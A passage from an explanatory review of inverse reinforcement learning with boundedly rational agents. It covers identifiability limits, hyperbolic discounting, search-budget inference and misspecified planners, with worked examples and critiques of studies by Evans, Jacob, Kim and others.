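- The planner ignores rewards and simply does what this person does, and every reward is zero.

A person who gets a sandwich at a kiosk may have got exactly what they wanted, may have hated the sandwich and always do what they like least, or may have wanted nothing. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because each combination of a goal and a way of choosing actions predicts everything they would ever do.

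Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, and by this measure the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Each consists of a description of the person's behaviour and a line or two of extra instructions, and any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce that behaviour. The true pair may well be longer, because it also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

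This result assumes that the observer considers every possible planner, but in practice observers consider far fewer. Baker and colleagues' observer, for example, considers only full-horizon planners with Boltzmann noise. The proof shows that an observer has to assume a restriction like this, because it can't be learned from the behaviour.

### Knowing the horizon is not always enough

Even an observer who knows how an agent plans may be unable to work out what it wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) assume that the observer knows the type of planner, how it weights later rewards, and how likely it is to take each action in every state. They also assume that every episode ends after a limited number of steps. More data cannot remove any uncertainty that remains under these conditions.

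Their results cover any rule for weighting later rewards. One such rule, which they call bounded planning, describes a planner with a short horizon and no heuristic for what lies beyond it.

Only exponential discounting, which multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, guarantees that an agent won't want to abandon its plans. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, and they come one step apart. The agent discounts hyperbolically, so the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while going home is worth 0, so the agent prefers to join. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

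Agents with the same reward function and the same discounting can act differently when deciding whether to join a gym. A naive agent joins because it expects to exercise, but then doesn't. A sophisticated agent predicts that it won't exercise, so it doesn't join. A resolute agent joins and exercises because it sticks to the plan it made at the start.

A short horizon leads to a different inconsistency. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't join the gym, because it sees the costs of 1 and 16 but not the benefits. If someone gives it a membership, it exercises, because the benefits are now one step away. An observer who saw it turn down the gym one day and exercise there the next could easily conclude that it had changed its mind.

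Some of an agent's wants may never affect what it does, so an observer can't infer them from its behavior. Suppose an agent can turn left and get 2 coins, or turn right into a one-way street with 1 coin at the entrance and a prize at the far end, five steps away. If the agent looks two steps ahead and ignores the rest, it turns left, whatever the prize is worth to it. An observer who knows the agent's horizon can predict every move, but can't learn how much the agent values the prize, however long they watch. If the observer wants to help by planning further ahead for the agent, they won't know which way it should go.

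Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If two planners weight rewards differently at some delay that can occur, there is an environment in which any reward function can be replaced by another that leaves the first planner's behavior exactly the same but changes the second's. Observing the first planner therefore doesn't tell the observer what the second would do.

They also prove a stronger version that covers nearly every environment, but it applies only if the two planners give different relative weights to a reward one step away. This excludes an important comparison, between a planner that looks two steps ahead and a full-horizon planner that doesn't discount, because both give the next step's reward full weight. For these two, they prove only that environments like the one-way street exist, and those could be rare.

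The proofs also allow any reward function. An observer who already knows that the agent wants one of two gems, and nothing else, can rule out most of the alternatives before the agent moves. The ambiguity is a much bigger problem for programs that estimate a separate reward for every state.

### What can restore an answer

The most promising way to tell a short horizon from a different goal is to watch the same person pursue the same goals in situations that differ in difficulty. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though no longer than before.

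Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the observer starts with three equally likely explanations. An agent that can find the route to its favourite star picks that star with probability 0.9. If it can't find the route, it picks the other star with probability 0.9.

| Explanation | Picks orange when both are easy | Picks blue when orange is hard | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers orange and searches far | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
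| Prefers orange and searches little | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Prefers blue | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |

Either choice alone would leave two explanations tied at 47 percent, but together they make a short search the most likely explanation. Neither impatience nor a dislike of walking can explain the switch, because the best route to the orange star is equally long both times. The Boltzmann rule can't explain it either, because it doesn't account for how hard a route is to find. But the observer has to be sure that the agent's preferences stayed the same, because the agent would have made the same two choices if it had grown tired of orange stars.

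Changing the environment can also reveal wants that an agent's earlier behavior didn't show. If the one-way street had a side exit just before the prize, the choice of an agent placed near the exit would show whether it valued the prize. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) on how much ambiguity an observer can remove by combining several environments.

The observer can also consider only certain planners, such as those that use the same search method and differ only in when they stop. This can give a definite answer from little data, but the answer depends on that assumption. An observer who allows for short searches but not for ignorance will mistake the newcomer at the kiosk for someone who didn't think ahead.

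Evidence other than choices is useful because it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as inferring goals from choices. An observer can ask people what they know, remind them of an option, or record where they look. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their estimates of people's foresight by changing how far ahead the same person can look, for instance with time pressure, and by recording activity in brain areas linked to planning. But time pressure may change what people want as well as how far they plan, because a person in a hurry may have more reason to want the nearest reward.

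### Temptation, ignorance and preference

Evans and colleagues built an observer that jointly infers what an agent likes, what it believes, how steeply it discounts the future, how noisy its choices are, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. They argue that treating systematic errors as noise can lead to serious mistakes. For example, a model could accurately predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and still be wrong about what they value.

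The agents in this study walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. One agent, Alice, follows the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Her route is inefficient whether she prefers the café or the doughnuts.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why Alice sets off for a café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6, a meal at the café is worth 10, and the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1 / (1 + d). When the shop is 10 steps away and the café 13, the doughnut is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the meal 10/14, or 0.71, so Alice heads for the café. When the shop is one step away and the café four, the doughnut is worth 3 and the meal 2, so she stops at the shop. Beth has similar tastes but predicts that she would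 give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

From Alice's walk, Evans and colleagues' observer concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. In the second case, she must like the café more than the shop, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

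Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people reason in the same way. In one, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the agent preferred the café. They also knew that the agent was well informed. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

In another experiment, participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the agent knew. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop or liking the further one better. The model's three most plausible explanations were the same as the participants'. The model gives temptation a lower probability because temptation explains these routes only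 if the values of the café and the doughnuts fall within a narrow range.

In the remaining experiment, fifty people saw three trips and judged what the agent really preferred. Two trips ended at the doughnut shop, and one ended at the café by Beth's long route. The model gave the café a probability of 0.59, and 54 percent of participants chose the café, whereas an observer who counts choices would say that the agent prefers doughnuts.

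This is weak evidence that the model agrees with people, though Evans and colleagues present it as agreement. Their margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and the usual 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points. The two percentages also measure different things. If every participant had reasoned exactly as the model does and then picked the more likely answer, all would have picked the café.

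A short planning horizon could also explain Alice's route, though the study didn't consider one. She may have liked doughnuts better all along and not thought of the shop until she was a few steps away. An observer who assumes this would conclude that she prefers the doughnuts, whereas one who assumes naive discounting would conclude that she prefers the café. Agreement with human judges can't settle which is right, because the judges don't know either. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

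### Inferring the search budget along with the goal

Jacob and colleagues' method estimates the agent's reward function and its search budget together. It assumes that the agent draws a budget before each action, searches until the budget runs out and then acts on what it has found. The observer doesn't see the budget, so it averages over all the possible ones:

P(action | goal) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(action | goal, b)

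Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which are search methods that can stop at any point and still give a usable answer, so they don't need a separate search for each budget. A search that examines 20 states must first examine 19, so the observer can run the longest search once and note at each point what the agent would have done if it had stopped there. Separate searches for budgets from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, while a single search takes 20. In the corridor, one search of 16 states shows what an agent that wants the red gem would do with any smaller budget.

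The observer still has to repeat the search for each goal it considers. The agent runs a new search before every action, as in the 2024 revision of the short-horizon model. This means the observer has no hidden plans to track, but it can't account for someone who sticks to one bad plan.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers each model got right. For the maze and the colour game, the comparison model uses the Boltzmann rule. For chess, it is a search program with a fixed budget and an adjustable setting for how much players rely on their first impressions.

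| Task | What the model had to predict | No search | Comparison model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The agent's next step | 5 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | The colour the speaker meant | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | The colour the speaker meant | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | The player's next move | 42.06 | 43.77 | 44.17 |

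The maze has five exits, each with its own reward, and the method had to estimate these rewards from the agents' movements. The budget model was right 44 percent of the time and the comparison model 20 percent, but the agents were simulations that planned exactly as the budget model assumes. A random guess among four directions would be right about 25 percent of the time, so the comparison model did surprisingly badly, and the gap may be due as much to its weakness as to the budget model's strength.

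The budget model recovered the budgets of the five simulated agents (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps) almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's noise estimates did not differ significantly between the agents, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that looked one step ahead from one that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to its estimates of the rewards. If they are right, the model was better at inferring how far ahead the agents searched than what their goals were. Some of the errors could also have come from the agents themselves, which chose their actions partly at random.

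In the colour game, a human speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. This is closer to inferring real people's goals, because the model has to infer which colour the speaker meant. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener will understand the description. The inferred budgets made sense. The weakest players apparently described colours literally, and better players sometimes thought about the listener. But the budget model was hardly any better at identifying the colour, and it did worse than the model with no reasoning about the listener when the researchers grouped rounds of the game by difficulty.

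Chess tests whether budgets help predict people's moves when the observer already knows they want to win. The budget model predicted four more moves in every thousand than the comparison model. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, much as laboratory studies of planning depth would suggest. These patterns are evidence that the budgets measure something real about how people search. But chess can't show that the method separates short searches from unusual goals, because every player has the same goal.

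### Depth or added flexibility

In Kim and colleagues' study of road crossing (52 participants) and highway driving (47 participants), the model that mixes several horizons predicted people's actions better than a standard full-horizon method. But for highway driving, the model has about four times as many adjustable parameters as the standard method, so it might do better simply because it is more flexible.

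The study includes several intermediate models that help separate the effect of depth from that of flexibility. The table gives the share of actions each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Full horizon, simpler reward | 0.551 | 0.644 |
| One short horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several horizons, same mixture throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
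| Several horizons, mixture depends on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |

The simpler reward leaves out an adjustment that the standard method learns but the short-horizon models don't use. For road crossing, the largest gain came from replacing the full-horizon planner with a single planner that looks five steps ahead, which supports the idea that depth matters. For driving, a single short horizon was only one percentage point better than the full-horizon model with the simpler reward. Most of the gain there came from mixing planners and letting the mixture change with the situation.

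The last two models in the table have the same planners and the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain why the last one did better. But the four planners also differ in ways unrelated to foresight, such as how often they wait or change lanes, and a program that can switch between them can use any of these differences. A fairer test of horizon length would mix four planners that all have the same horizon. If that mixture predicted people's actions equally well, the benefit would have come from the choice of planners, not their horizons. The study's comparison models don't include such a mixture.

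Even the gain from a single short horizon may come from easier training, because the horizon also determines how much a planner's training relies on its learned estimate of later rewards. If a horizon of five steps does well for this reason, its success would be little evidence of how far ahead people look.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for the highway task. Drivers did nothing in 79 percent of the steps used for testing, so always predicting "do nothing" would have been more accurate than every model in the table. Learning rewards is harder than only predicting actions, because the rewards must also explain why people act, but the comparison shows that a difference of a few points in accuracy may mean little.

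The assumed horizon affected the estimated rewards less than it affected the predictions. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards estimated by their main model with those estimated by the standard full-horizon method. The correlation averaged about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. When they retrained the main model from a different random start, the two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the assumed horizon therefore changed the estimated rewards only a little more than repeating the training did. Kim and colleagues don't claim that these rewards are what people truly wanted, and they advise against using them to predict behaviour in other environments.

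Kim and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover known changes in planning horizon. They simulated people whose horizon changed near vehicles, then estimated the size of the change from the simulated behaviour. For road crossing, the estimates put the simulated people in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.90). But when the simulated people used the same mixture of horizons everywhere, the typical estimated change was still 0.18 steps, compared with 0.73 when there was a real change. Kim and colleagues add that people who merely act more erratically near vehicles could also appear to change their horizon.

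On the highway, the estimated changes were hard to reproduce. Individual drivers' results from different training runs correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28. When the estimates were averaged over three runs, drivers with larger changes tended to score higher on a questionnaire about acting without thinking (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task performance). Such links suggest that the estimates reflect some lasting difference between people, which could be in their foresight or in how erratically they drive.

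### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

Nobody's planning matches a model exactly, so it matters how badly an observer does when its assumptions are wrong. Researchers can test this by running the observer on agents that plan differently. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their short-horizon observer on optimal agents, noisy agents and people. The corridor shows what can go wrong in each case.

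The observer from the earlier calculation assumes that half of all searches are too short to reveal the lock and that 2 percent of steps are accidents. If the agent actually plans perfectly and wants the red gem, it goes left for the key, and the observer strongly favours red after one step. If the agent wants the yellow gem, the observer takes much longer to become confident. It still gives red a probability of one third when the agent reaches the box, and yellow reaches 0.99 only when the agent takes one more step and passes the box, so the wrong assumption delays the right answer but doesn't prevent it.

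Suppose the agent has a full horizon but makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. An agent that wants the yellow gem then starts with a step left 12 percent of the time. The observer expects this only 2 percent of the time, so after that step it is too confident that the agent wants red, giving it a probability of 0.96 instead of the correct 0.88. At the box, the observer is too uncertain. It gives red a probability of one in three, although only about one in 3,000 of the agents that walk straight there want the red gem.

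People probably differ from both kinds of agent, and the observer doesn't know how many of their searches are too short. If half the searches are, a third of the people who walk straight to the box want the red gem. An observer that assumes a full horizon with β = 1 assigns a probability of only 0.0003 to each of these people wanting the red gem. If it stops watching at the box and helps them all get the yellow gem, it will be wrong about a third of them despite being almost certain each time.
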